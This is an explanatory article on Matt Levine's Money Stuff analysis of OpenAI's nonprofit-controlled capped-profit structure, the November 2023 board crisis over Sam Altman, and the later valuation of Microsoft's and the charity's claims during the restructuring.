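# Matt Levine on OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the 2023 board crisis

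## Matt Levine, Money Stuff and OpenAI's structure before November 2023

Matt Levine is an American financial columnist who writes Money Stuff, Bloomberg Opinion's weekday newsletter. OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Since 2019 it has been a business with outside investors, legally controlled by a charity. In November 2023 the charity's board used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Levine has often written about the arrangement since then, asking whether a nonprofit with legal control can hold a commercial AI laboratory to its mission when other people supply the money and do the work.

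### Levine's training and method

Levine studied classics at Harvard, taught high-school Latin, earned a law degree at Yale and clerked at the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. From 2005 to 2007, near the peak of a merger boom, he was a junior lawyer at the takeover firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. He told Barry Ritholtz in *Transcript*, a January 2024 interview, that he loved arguing with the other side over commas in a merger agreement. He then spent four years at Goldman Sachs, on a desk that sold companies equity derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a share price. He told Ritholtz that much of the job was reading securities law, tax rules and accounting standards closely enough to find an advantageous way to work within them. He left for Dealbreaker, a comic financial blog, in 2011 and moved to Bloomberg in 2013, where a morning round-up of links grew into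 Money Stuff. More than 300,000 people received it by early 2024. He also co-hosts a podcast of the same name with Katie Greifeld.

A merger lawyer reads a contract to learn who may decide, who may refuse and what happens if somebody walks away, while a derivatives banker works out what each party receives in each possible outcome and learns to distrust headline figures. In *Matt Levine Live at Bloomberg HQ*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Levine about the quadrillion dollars of derivatives outstanding. Levine replied that hardly anyone could lose a sum like that, and that people in the market look instead at how much a position gains or loses when prices move. Someone with both habits will tend to see a company as a set of separate rights to make decisions and to receive money, which different people can hold.

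His way of explaining also comes from his time at the bank. He told Olunkwa (2026), in *Matt Levine*, that he would work through a layered trade with mathematicians, accountants and tax specialists, then fly to somewhere like Nebraska and explain it to a finance chief in three sentences. He now likes to start with a general principle and then turn to the news. In an item on OpenAI in *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals* (Levine, 2025), he opens by saying that "the essence of finance is time travel", then describes a widget factory that borrows today against the widgets it will sell later.

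Levine also often uses numbered models. In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine (2025) set out his "dumb simple model" of the company: (1) a nonprofit that controls OpenAI and has a mission, (2) a for-profit company that employs the people, raises the money, and builds and sells the AI models, and (3) a complicated set of claims on that company's future profits. The model is crude, but it separates control, work and money, and most of what he has written about OpenAI concerns the mismatches between them.

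Levine also invents dialogue. He told Ritholtz that he has written a lot of it for Elon Musk, usually in phone calls with lawyers who are telling Musk he can't do something. In *OpenAI*, Levine's column of 21 November 2023, the board appears beside a happy researcher and says "hey this edge is too cutting". The silly line sums up how a director's job differs from an engineer's.

Levine's focus on structure has limits. He told Olunkwa that he tends to "experience the structure first" and cared more about how OpenAI's set-up created problems than about the clash of personalities. He said in July 2025 that a nonprofit parent over a for-profit subsidiary "almost guarantees internal friction", but the friction had been public for some time by then, so he was explaining it in hindsight. An account built from legal rights and payoffs is also little help in judging whether a particular director had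 good reasons to distrust a particular chief executive.

### A charity that needed billions

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They aimed to advance digital intelligence for the good of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the founding announcement, which the business newsletter Stratechery reproduces in *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*. The mission later became to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most valuable work, benefits everyone. The nonprofit, whose legal entity is OpenAI, Inc., is a public charity exempt from US federal income tax. It has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025.

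Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act for a particular beneficiary or purpose and to put their own interests second. In an ordinary company, directors in practice owe this duty to the shareholders, who can vote them out. A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe the duty to its mission. OpenAI's articles of incorporation rule out working for "the private gain of any person", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against the company's later restructuring. In his column of 21 November, Levine wondered whom such a board answers to, and could suggest only the directors' own consciences. That slightly overstates the board's independence, since the attorneys general of Delaware and California have authority over the charity. But in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, the law professors Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) doubted that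 regulators with depleted budgets could intervene effectively.

A charity cannot sell shares, so OpenAI relied on donations. Backers had pledged $1 billion, but *Non-profit motives*, in The Economist, reports that OpenAI puts the amount it received at about $130 million. Musk left the board in February 2018 and, according to Stratechery, stopped funding OpenAI's operations after the others rebuffed his attempt to take it over. Meanwhile, the researchers had concluded that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power. When it announced its new structure, OpenAI (2019) said it would need billions of dollars over the coming years for computers and for people to use them. Altman told a conference that October that the group would need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". For comparison, Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit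 Has Ever Raised*, cited the United Way, a charity network that says it raises $4.6 billion a year.

### Capped profit

In March 2019, OpenAI introduced a for-profit subsidiary with what it called a "capped-profit" structure. Investors and employees would hold claims on the subsidiary's profits, much as they would in a start-up, but each investor's return would stop at a limit agreed in advance, and any profits beyond the limits would go to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times the money they put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion.

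A cap that high would have almost no practical effect at an ordinary company. It makes sense only if one takes seriously OpenAI's stated expectation that it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. In that case, nearly all the money would be above the cap and go to the charity. If OpenAI became only a very good software business, the charity might get almost nothing.

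The cap of 100 times did not apply to every investor, though it is often remembered that way. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a widely read forum note, corrects this mistake. OpenAI negotiated later caps investor by investor, and Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was by then in single digits. The Economist reported a further change, under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If that increase compounds, a cap doubles in about four years and grows sixfold in ten, so it limits patient investors much less. There was also an agreed order of payment, called the profit waterfall, which became important when OpenAI later tried to turn these capped claims into ordinary shares.

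OpenAI wrote further protections for its mission into the contracts because capping returns would not have been enough to put the mission first. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary at a time. Directors with stakes could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about paying investors. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if that meant reduced or zero payouts.

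Delaware law lets the members of a limited liability company change its managers' duties by contract, and OpenAI did so. Not For Private Gain describes how the operating company modified its fiduciary duties to match the charity's, putting the mission and Charter first, and how the charity's full management control gave its board the power to carry out those duties.

### Who controlled what in late 2023

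By the autumn of 2023 there were several companies between the charity and the business that sold ChatGPT. Aprill and her colleagues trace the chain through a limited partnership. OpenAI's own structure page no longer named that partnership and showed a holding company instead, according to a summary by dragonwriter, a commenter on the Hacker News forum. From the top down, the chain ran roughly like this:

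1. OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, had a board of six, three of whom worked at OpenAI.
2. OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit owned, managed the companies below it.
3. A holding company, partly the nonprofit's own, contained the stakes of employees and most outside investors.
4. OpenAI Global, LLC, the operating company, did the commercial work. The holding company owned most of it, and Microsoft had its interest at this level.

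The small company in second place did most of the legal work. In a limited partnership the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners contribute money or labour and share the profits without managing anything. OpenAI used the same division all the way down. The nonprofit therefore did not need a majority of the profits, or any particular share of them, in order to be in charge. It needed to own the manager. (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz did not know how large a financial share the manager held.)

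Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) governed a holding entity in which employees had units that vested over four years. Members could not transfer their units without the company's consent. When the company arranged a sale, its manager, OpenAI GP, decided how many units could be sold, at what price, and who could buy and sell. A member who left and did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost the units. So even employees who wanted to sell their units depended on OpenAI GP, which the charity owned. Altman signed for OpenAI GP as its chief executive. On paper the nonprofit's board oversaw him, but he also ran the entity through which it exercised control.

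Microsoft, which was not part of the first round, invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had invested about $13 billion by 2023. In return, it got a capped share of profits and a commercial partnership, under which it was to be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could still decline to license anything contrary to its mission. The licence did not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. Lawyers and journalists later called this term the AGI clause. In principle, the directors could end Microsoft's access to new technology by determining that OpenAI had reached AGI.

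Microsoft had no seat on that board and no other governance rights, which are legal powers to choose directors, dismiss executives or block decisions, as distinct from rights to money. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that large venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had no say either. Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino how unusual it was for people who provide that much capital to get no voice or oversight in return. OpenAI's website described Microsoft as a "minority owner" before changing the wording to "minority economic interest". Levine attributed the change to antitrust worries, but the second phrase is also more exact.

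Microsoft had no vote, but it still had some leverage. It supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, and Stratechery pointed out that it held a perpetual licence to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology, including source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### "In the spirit of a donation"

OpenAI warned investors about this in a purple box at the front of its investment paperwork. The version in the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation" and said it would be hard to know "what role money will play" once AGI existed.

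The rest of the warning is drier and has more legal effect. The company existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and its duty to that mission took precedence over any obligation to generate a profit. It might never make a profit and had no obligation to try. It could also reinvest all of its cash flow in research without owing the investors anything, so even a very profitable OpenAI could have paid them nothing for years. An investor who later complained that the managers had neglected returns would already have agreed to that in writing.

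The sentence about money after AGI is a guess about economics, placed in a contract. A capped return is a fixed number of dollars, and if machines came to do most valuable work, nobody in 2023 could say what those dollars would buy or whether owning them would matter much. Levine (2024), in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, was delighted by the sentence. He told Money Stuff readers that, as a former Goldman derivatives banker, he was pained that he had never dismissed a client's valuation worries on those grounds.

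Microsoft received profit rights and technology for its billions, so its investment was a donation in spirit only. Investors also put a high value on their claims. In November 2023 they were about to launch a tender offer, an organised purchase of shares from existing holders, that would let employees sell at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. "There were willing buyers and sellers at that price," Levine wrote in a column excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*. Buyers at that price cannot have given much weight to the board's right to pay them nothing. This supports Levine's remark, in his column of 21 November, that for some years "nobody really thought of OpenAI as a nonprofit".

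For Levine, who writes about corporate control, OpenAI was an unusually clear example of investors without any. Ordinarily, investors elect a company's directors, and if the directors perform badly enough, an outsider can buy the shares and replace them. OpenAI's investors had no vote, and the charity at the top had no shares for anyone to buy. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a "built-in conflict" at both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, because each company raises money from people who want profit and then lets self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up. In a column on 20 November 2023 that Fortune (2023) quotes, Levine wrote, "The board has all the governance rights, and the investors have none," and added that the investors had the money.

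The same week, Levine wrote a hypothetical that took the documents literally, and Willison (2023) reposted its ending. It reads as farce, but each legal step follows from the contracts. OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, and the board hands the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye". The investors wail and gnash their teeth, but they have no legal recourse because they signed up to these terms. The machine then solves all of humanity's problems, nobody needs a Microsoft product any more, and capitalism ends.

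Altman had pointed to the board's power as a reason to trust the company. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023. Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled the remark six months later in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*.

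## November 2023: the board's legal power against the staff and the investors

The board did fire him, on Friday 17 November 2023. Four of the six directors voted for it: Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), who writes a newsletter on AI, compiled the facts of the first few days in *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*. The whole episode ran roughly as follows:

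- On Friday the directors dismissed Altman on a video call that left out Brockman, their own chairman. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They had told her the night before, and they gave Microsoft one minute's notice. Their public statement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman lost his board seat and quit.
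- Over the weekend investors and executives pressed for Altman's return, and the directors let two deadlines for their own resignation pass. On Sunday they replaced Murati, who was trying to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft.
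- On Monday 20 November, 505 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter telling the board to resign and threatening to follow Altman. The count eventually reached 745. Sutskever signed too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the firing.
- Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new initial board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo.

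Levine published columns on the Monday and the Tuesday, before anybody knew how it would end.

### "Controls" or "MONEY"

OpenAI's own organisation chart used the word "controls" to mark the board's authority over the companies below it. In his column of 20 November, *Who Controls OpenAI?*, Levine wrote "MONEY" over Microsoft's minority stake on the chart, then asked which of the two words showed who controlled OpenAI. O'Reilly's *The big takeaways from the chaos at OpenAI* (2023) repeats the joke.

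Legally, the board controlled OpenAI, since only it had governance rights. But most of the company's value depended on staff who could leave. Levine granted that the directors could go on running OpenAI forever "as a technical matter of controlling the relevant legal entities", but asked what the point would be if everyone quit to join Altman at Microsoft. Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, took Levine's line "But they have the money", from the same passage, as a refrain for modern philanthropy in general.

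The hypothetical about the end of capitalism, which Willison reposted, reverses the balance of power. The investors can only wail, because the board is doing what the contract says. This works because the story takes place after the machine has been built, when the board needs no more money or researchers. In November 2023 OpenAI still had to pay for its next model and persuade people to build it. The contract dealt thoroughly with investors' claims on money they had already put in, but it gave nobody a reason to put in more and could not make engineers keep working. The board's rights would have been most useful after the mission had succeeded, but it had to use them while OpenAI still needed investors and staff.

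Levine also guessed at the board's motives. He wrote that the directors might really have feared an AI apocalypse, but that those fears were also "a metaphor for Silicon Valley capitalism". In his reading, they saw a chief executive too keen on market share, profit and expansion, and stopped him. This guess has held up less well than his account of who held which rights, because the directors' later explanations are mostly about Altman's honesty.

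### A mission with a condition

On 21 November Levine considered OpenAI as a charity rather than a start-up. The staff of a charity often care more about its mission than the directors do, he wrote, because they work on it all day while the directors have other jobs. But the staff also need an income. A charity that feeds the homeless may have to choose between buying more food and raising salaries, and directors who don't receive those salaries are better placed to decide. Economists use the term "agency cost" for the loss an organisation bears when the people who do its work have aims that differ from its purpose.

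The gap between the mission and the staff's aims was extreme at OpenAI. Levine paraphrased the mission as being first to build AGI, but only if OpenAI could do it safely. People talented and driven enough to be first will probably be keener on AI than the mission calls for, and anyone very nervous about AGI probably won't get there first. So the board hires the keen ones and keeps "a watchful eye on them". Money widened the gap, because employees could earn millions of dollars a year and were about to sell equity in the tender offer. A director who stopped the work for the sake of the mission would cost them a fortune.

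In their letter, the staff accused the board of having told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission", and offered this as proof that the directors were unfit. Levine's response to the board's statement was "Yes!" The mission was to build AGI if it was safe, and a laboratory that finds it has built something unsafe should "delete the code and burn down the building". The board has to decide when to do that, because the staff are too conflicted to destroy their own work.

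Levine was defending the board's authority, not its judgement. He called the directors "outside kibbitzers". The staff knew the technology but also rather liked building it, and he guessed he would bet on them being right over the board. He also doubted that destroying OpenAI would prevent dangerous AI, since competitors "will gleefully hire the staff". Microsoft had by then promised a job to every OpenAI employee, so closing the laboratory might have moved the work to a company not controlled by a charity.

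The argument is weaker where it bets on the staff. Their expertise would help them judge whether a model was dangerous, but the board's stated complaint was about what Altman had told the directors, which most researchers could not observe. Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". So the directors had not decided that the condition in the mission had failed, and Levine's image of a burning building describes a power they had, not how they used it.

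Candour still matters to a conditional mission, because the board needs reliable information before it can decide whether to stop. Directors who meet only occasionally learn from the chief executive whether the work is safe, and they can't judge that if they can't believe him. The remark about destroying the company could also mean, more narrowly, that an OpenAI that survived only by giving Altman a free hand might serve the mission worse than no OpenAI at all.

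### The board, the staff and Microsoft

The directors said almost nothing at the time and gave their fullest explanation later, much of it in testimony at the spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report on her video deposition, McCauley joined the board in 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure meant to resist pressure from investors. That structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, but by 2023 the directors were worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Toner had given examples in May 2024, saying that Altman withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

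David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation, and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of its most important duties. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer $1,500 an hour and asked him to assume facts that they still had to prove, including that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that, on those facts, a board could not accept the conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His view goes further than anything in Levine's column, because it makes honest checking part of the mission regardless of what the checks would have found.

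The directors also had no duty to anyone to run OpenAI as an $86 billion company. D'Angelo had told Forbes in January 2023 that there was "no outcome where this organization is one of the big five technology companies". When staff suggested to Sutskever that the firing was a coup, he answered that it was the board "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

The staff disputed that the board was serving the mission. They wrote that they had built the best models, that their work on safety and governance shaped "global norms", and that the board had put all this at risk. They had asked many times for specific facts, but told the board "you have never provided any written evidence". Within two days the directors had also removed the interim chief executive they had picked. Levine's model explains why employees with equity would resist, but it doesn't address the complaint that people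 asked to give up their work deserve a reason. It also divides the two camps a little too neatly, because Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever and worked on keeping very capable AI under human control, also said the board should resign.

Microsoft argued for continuity. It had built OpenAI's technology into products from Windows to Office and, according to Stratechery, was investing heavily in infrastructure designed for OpenAI. Nadella testified that he never got "a specific answer" about why the board had fired Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. Courthouse News reported that he called the episode "amateur city" and said he had wanted to reassure customers and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

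Accounts differ on how hard Microsoft pushed the board. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reported that Nadella denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft had been trying to stabilise OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said Nadella had played a key role in reinstating Altman and choosing the new board. The two accounts are compatible. On the Monday Nadella wrote that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear, so he had not publicly told the board to do anything. But once every employee had a job waiting at Microsoft, the board had to take the staff's threat to leave seriously.

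### Why the board lost

"It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker. Strictly, the board could fire Altman but could not keep him from returning. One explanation is that legal control gives little power to a board that depends on other people for money and labour. The other is that these directors handled the dismissal badly, and a better-prepared board could have made it last.

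There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI depended on its investors. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft's $10 billion investment*, reported the day after the firing that Microsoft had wired only a small part of its latest investment. The rest was to come in instalments, and a significant portion of the total was computing time rather than cash. OpenAI's main backer therefore still held much of what it had promised. Other investors had no vote on the board, but they could make its decision cost employees money. Fortune (2023) reported that they were threatening to pull out of the sale of employees' shares, which gave employees a reason to leave, or at least to threaten to, unless Altman came back.

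Stratechery's Ben Thompson concluded that the directors were doing their job but "ultimately had no leverage", because OpenAI lacked the capital to be independent. Marcus, in *No one person should be trusted here*, quoted a similar argument that OpenAI had in effect given control to one corporation by relying on it for most of its cash and computing power, regardless of OpenAI's governance documents. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, suggested at the trial that OpenAI had partly chosen this dependence. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's leaders had believed since at least 2019 that the mission did require it.

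The board had also clearly prepared badly. It had no settled successor, and Murati was in touch with Altman, whom she had replaced. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that Altman texted her during the ouster to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad", and that she replied, "Sam this is very bad". McCauley said the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", but the board offered the staff no competing story.

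The board had the material to explain why it fired Altman. Sutskever testified that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception and poor management, and The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he and others had compiled about 70 pages of messages and documents for the board. The former directors described their reasons clearly enough in court, citing a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A string of small deceptions is harder to explain in a press statement than one large one, and publishing the details may have carried legal risks. Even so, the employees who signed the letter had seen only one vague sentence about candour, with no evidence to support it.

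Sutskever's conduct is the best test of whether an explanation from the board would have been enough. He knew the evidence about as well as anyone. He testified that Altman's leadership had worried him for about a year, and he called the situation a "Hail Mary". Yet on the Monday he signed the staff's letter and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. Murati had also raised concerns about Altman before the firing, and her name was first on the letter. Both already knew why the board had acted, but over the weekend they learned that OpenAI might lose most of its staff. Their reversal supports the view that OpenAI's dependence on its staff decided the matter.

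That doesn't settle the question, because the collapse had already begun by Monday. A fuller account on the Friday might have held back enough of the other employees to prevent it, though no witness can say whether it would have. The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft began planning to absorb OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff almost as soon as the board had fired Altman. But the plan needed employees who wanted to go. The board was in a weak position from the start, and it did very little to earn the trust of a good part of the staff, which was the only thing that might have strengthened it.

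Altman gave a different account, telling the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and criticising how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whose account was right.

Legal control gave the board some leverage, even that week. Levine observed that a nonprofit is in trouble if its staff quit, whereas directors are "pretty replaceable". But only OpenAI's directors could appoint their replacements, so Microsoft, the investors and more than 700 employees had to bargain with a handful of people. In return for the old board's agreement, D'Angelo stayed on as a director, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

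These gains did not last long. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI released no written report. Campbell testified that she had worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and the Superalignment team.

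### Still an $86 billion nonprofit

Most of this was still unsettled in late November 2023. The new board had three members and was expected to grow to nine, and Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Microsoft and Altman both wanted seats. Around 27 November, in a column excerpted by OODA Loop, Levine asked what OpenAI should now be worth. It had been valued at $86 billion ten days earlier, then apparently at zero during the crisis, when several investors were "noisily saying" that they would write off their stakes and Microsoft was about to get most of the staff for nothing.

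Levine argued that OpenAI might be worth less after the crisis, because investors had watched it fall apart over a weekend and should now be more careful. He had suggested that the lesson might be "don't invest in nonprofits at an $86 billion valuation". But he also argued that it might be worth more. The flaws had been there from the beginning, so investors had presumably allowed for them in the old price, and now that Altman had won, the company would be "less weird and nonprofit-y and afraid of its own shadow".

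The argument for a higher price assumes that buyers had taken the donation warning seriously. If they hadn't, the crisis gave them new information and the price should have fallen. Stuttaford, in *AI: Corporate Governance*, recalls that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested, dismissed qualms about the structure: "If you're talking about changing the world, who freaking cares?"

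The crisis gave the investors no new legal rights. The nonprofit still controlled the same companies under the same agreements, and its board could still dismiss the chief executive and decline to pay anyone a profit. The board's membership had changed, and so had everyone's expectations of what would happen if it tried to use these powers. The share sale went ahead after Altman's return.

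## What the nonprofit was owed when OpenAI became a more ordinary company

Within a year of Altman's return, OpenAI had raised money at a $157 billion valuation and was planning to replace its capped claims with ordinary shares, which required deciding how many shares each claim was worth. Microsoft's claim was the largest and one of the hardest to value. Levine worked through it in *Who Owns OpenAI?*, his Money Stuff column of 21 October 2024.

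### The profit waterfall

Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, but it didn't own a fixed percentage of OpenAI. Its share of the profits changed as the profits added up. Levine took the terms from the Wall Street Journal:

1. Earlier investors got the first $194 million of profit, and Microsoft got none of it.
2. Microsoft got 75% of the next $17.3 billion. Earlier investors and employees shared the other 25%.
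3. Microsoft then got 49% of a further layer, with 41% going to employees, 8% to other investors and 2% to the nonprofit. Levine didn't know how large this layer was.
4. Above the caps, the nonprofit got everything.

Levine supposed that Microsoft's payout was capped at ten times its investment, or $137.5 billion. He called that a plausible order of magnitude but said he had no idea what the real cap was. Microsoft would first collect about $13 billion from its 75% share of profits, leaving $124.5 billion to reach the cap. Its share would then fall to 49%, so collecting the rest would take about $254 billion of further profit. Payments to Microsoft would therefore stop once OpenAI had earned roughly $272 billion in total.

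On these assumptions Microsoft would get 73.5% of the profits if OpenAI earned $10 billion in total, about 51.8% if it earned $157 billion, and 13.75% if it earned $1 trillion. Levine used $157 billion because a company's valuation is a crude estimate of what its future profits are worth today. (He admitted in a footnote that he was sliding between profits and their present value.)

Converting the claim into stock therefore meant agreeing on a forecast. Microsoft had hired Morgan Stanley, and OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs. Levine expected Morgan Stanley to argue that profits would be modest, since Microsoft would then be due about 75% of them and could ask for about 75% of the stock. He expected Goldman to argue that profits would be astronomical and that Microsoft should be happy with 10% of the stock. He imagined OpenAI's old warning about the role of money after AGI on the first page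 of Goldman's presentation. In theory, Goldman could have argued that OpenAI would never earn $100 million, which would leave Microsoft with nothing, but Levine wrote that this "seems harder".

Goldman's argument was awkward for its own client, because the larger OpenAI's future profits were, the more of them belonged to the nonprofit. A forecast high enough to shrink Microsoft's stake to 10% would have given the nonprofit more than three-quarters of the company.

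### Extending the sums to the charity

Levine calculated only Microsoft's share. The nonprofit's figures in this table follow from his waterfall and assumed cap. The last column shows what the nonprofit would get from a flat 26% of profits, the size of the stake it eventually received.

| OpenAI's lifetime profits | Microsoft, under the waterfall | Nonprofit, under the waterfall | Nonprofit, with a flat 26% |
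|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7.35 billion | $0 | $2.6 billion |
| $157 billion | $81.3 billion | $2.8 billion | $40.8 billion |
| $272 billion | $137.5 billion | about $5 billion | about $71 billion |
| $360 billion | $137.5 billion | about $94 billion | about $94 billion |
| $1 trillion | $137.5 billion | about $733 billion | $260 billion |

Under its old claim, the charity would have received 2% of the 49% layer, or about $5 billion, and then every dollar above $272 billion. The flat stake pays it more only if lifetime profits stay below roughly $360 billion. At the $157 billion valuation, the old claim would have paid the charity less than 2% of the profits. If lifetime profits went far above $360 billion, the charity would have owned most of OpenAI.

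The break-even figure assumes that all the capped investors and employees stop receiving money at the same moment, although OpenAI had negotiated caps separately. It also assumes that nobody held uncapped shares, which was doubtful by May 2025, since Levine wrote that every investor's cash flows had been capped "until recently". If holders of uncapped shares took half of everything above $272 billion, the break-even point would rise to about $545 billion.

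The assumed cap may also have been too high. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to a combined $100 billion or so of profits. With that total in the same waterfall, the charity would collect everything above roughly $165 billion, and the break-even point would fall to about $220 billion.

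### Musk's price

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business, keep a stake in it and run charitable programmes in fields such as health care and education. The first outside price for what the nonprofit would be giving up came in February 2025, when a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion. Altman refused and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion. According to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*, Musk's group was bidding for the nonprofit's assets, meaning its control of the for-profit and its right to profits above the caps.

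*Sure Elon Musk Might Buy OpenAI* (Levine, 2025) began with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors met their bankers to discuss "exactly one question", which was whether the company was worth more without Musk than the $44 billion he had offered. They decided it wasn't and accepted, although many employees and users were unhappy.

Fortune (2025) explained that OpenAI's directors, as the board of a nonprofit, had no duty to take the best price. They had to ask whether Musk's bid or OpenAI's own plan would do more for the mission, a choice that Rose Chan Loui, one of the law professors who had traced OpenAI's structure, discussed on 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*. They could therefore refuse Musk on the ground that he was the wrong owner. But Fortune also pointed out that a refusal would make it hard for OpenAI's executives to justify paying the charity less than $97 billion.

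Under Levine's waterfall, the charity's profit rights alone would pay out $97.4 billion only if OpenAI earned about $364 billion, more than twice its valuation four months earlier. Some of the price must have been for control, or for the chance of enormous profits. (Musk also ran a competitor and may have wanted to make the restructuring expensive.)

Musk's bid seems to have had little effect on the nonprofit's percentage. Levine's October 2024 column had already cited a report that the nonprofit would get "at least a 25% stake", and it ended up with 26%. Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, could promise a stake worth more than $100 billion, above Musk's price, because OpenAI's valuation had risen so much in the meantime. The nonprofit's terms did improve in another way, because by then it was also going to keep control.

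### Why the new money wanted ordinary stock

Levine noted in *Who Owns OpenAI?* that OpenAI could have become an ordinary for-profit and left the waterfall alone. He said this would be messy because anyone buying new stock would first have to value Microsoft's "weird claim" to work out what was left for everyone else. He thought it better to settle the value once, by negotiation. OpenAI made much the same argument in a statement that the economist Brad DeLong quotes, saying that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

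The investors had put this preference into their contracts. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, the backers in OpenAI's last two funding rounds could reportedly reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI failed to shed its nonprofit controls by certain dates. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* observed that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, seemed unfazed, which suggests that the caps had worried it more than the nonprofit's control. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank approved a further $22.5 billion that October on condition that OpenAI complete the restructuring.

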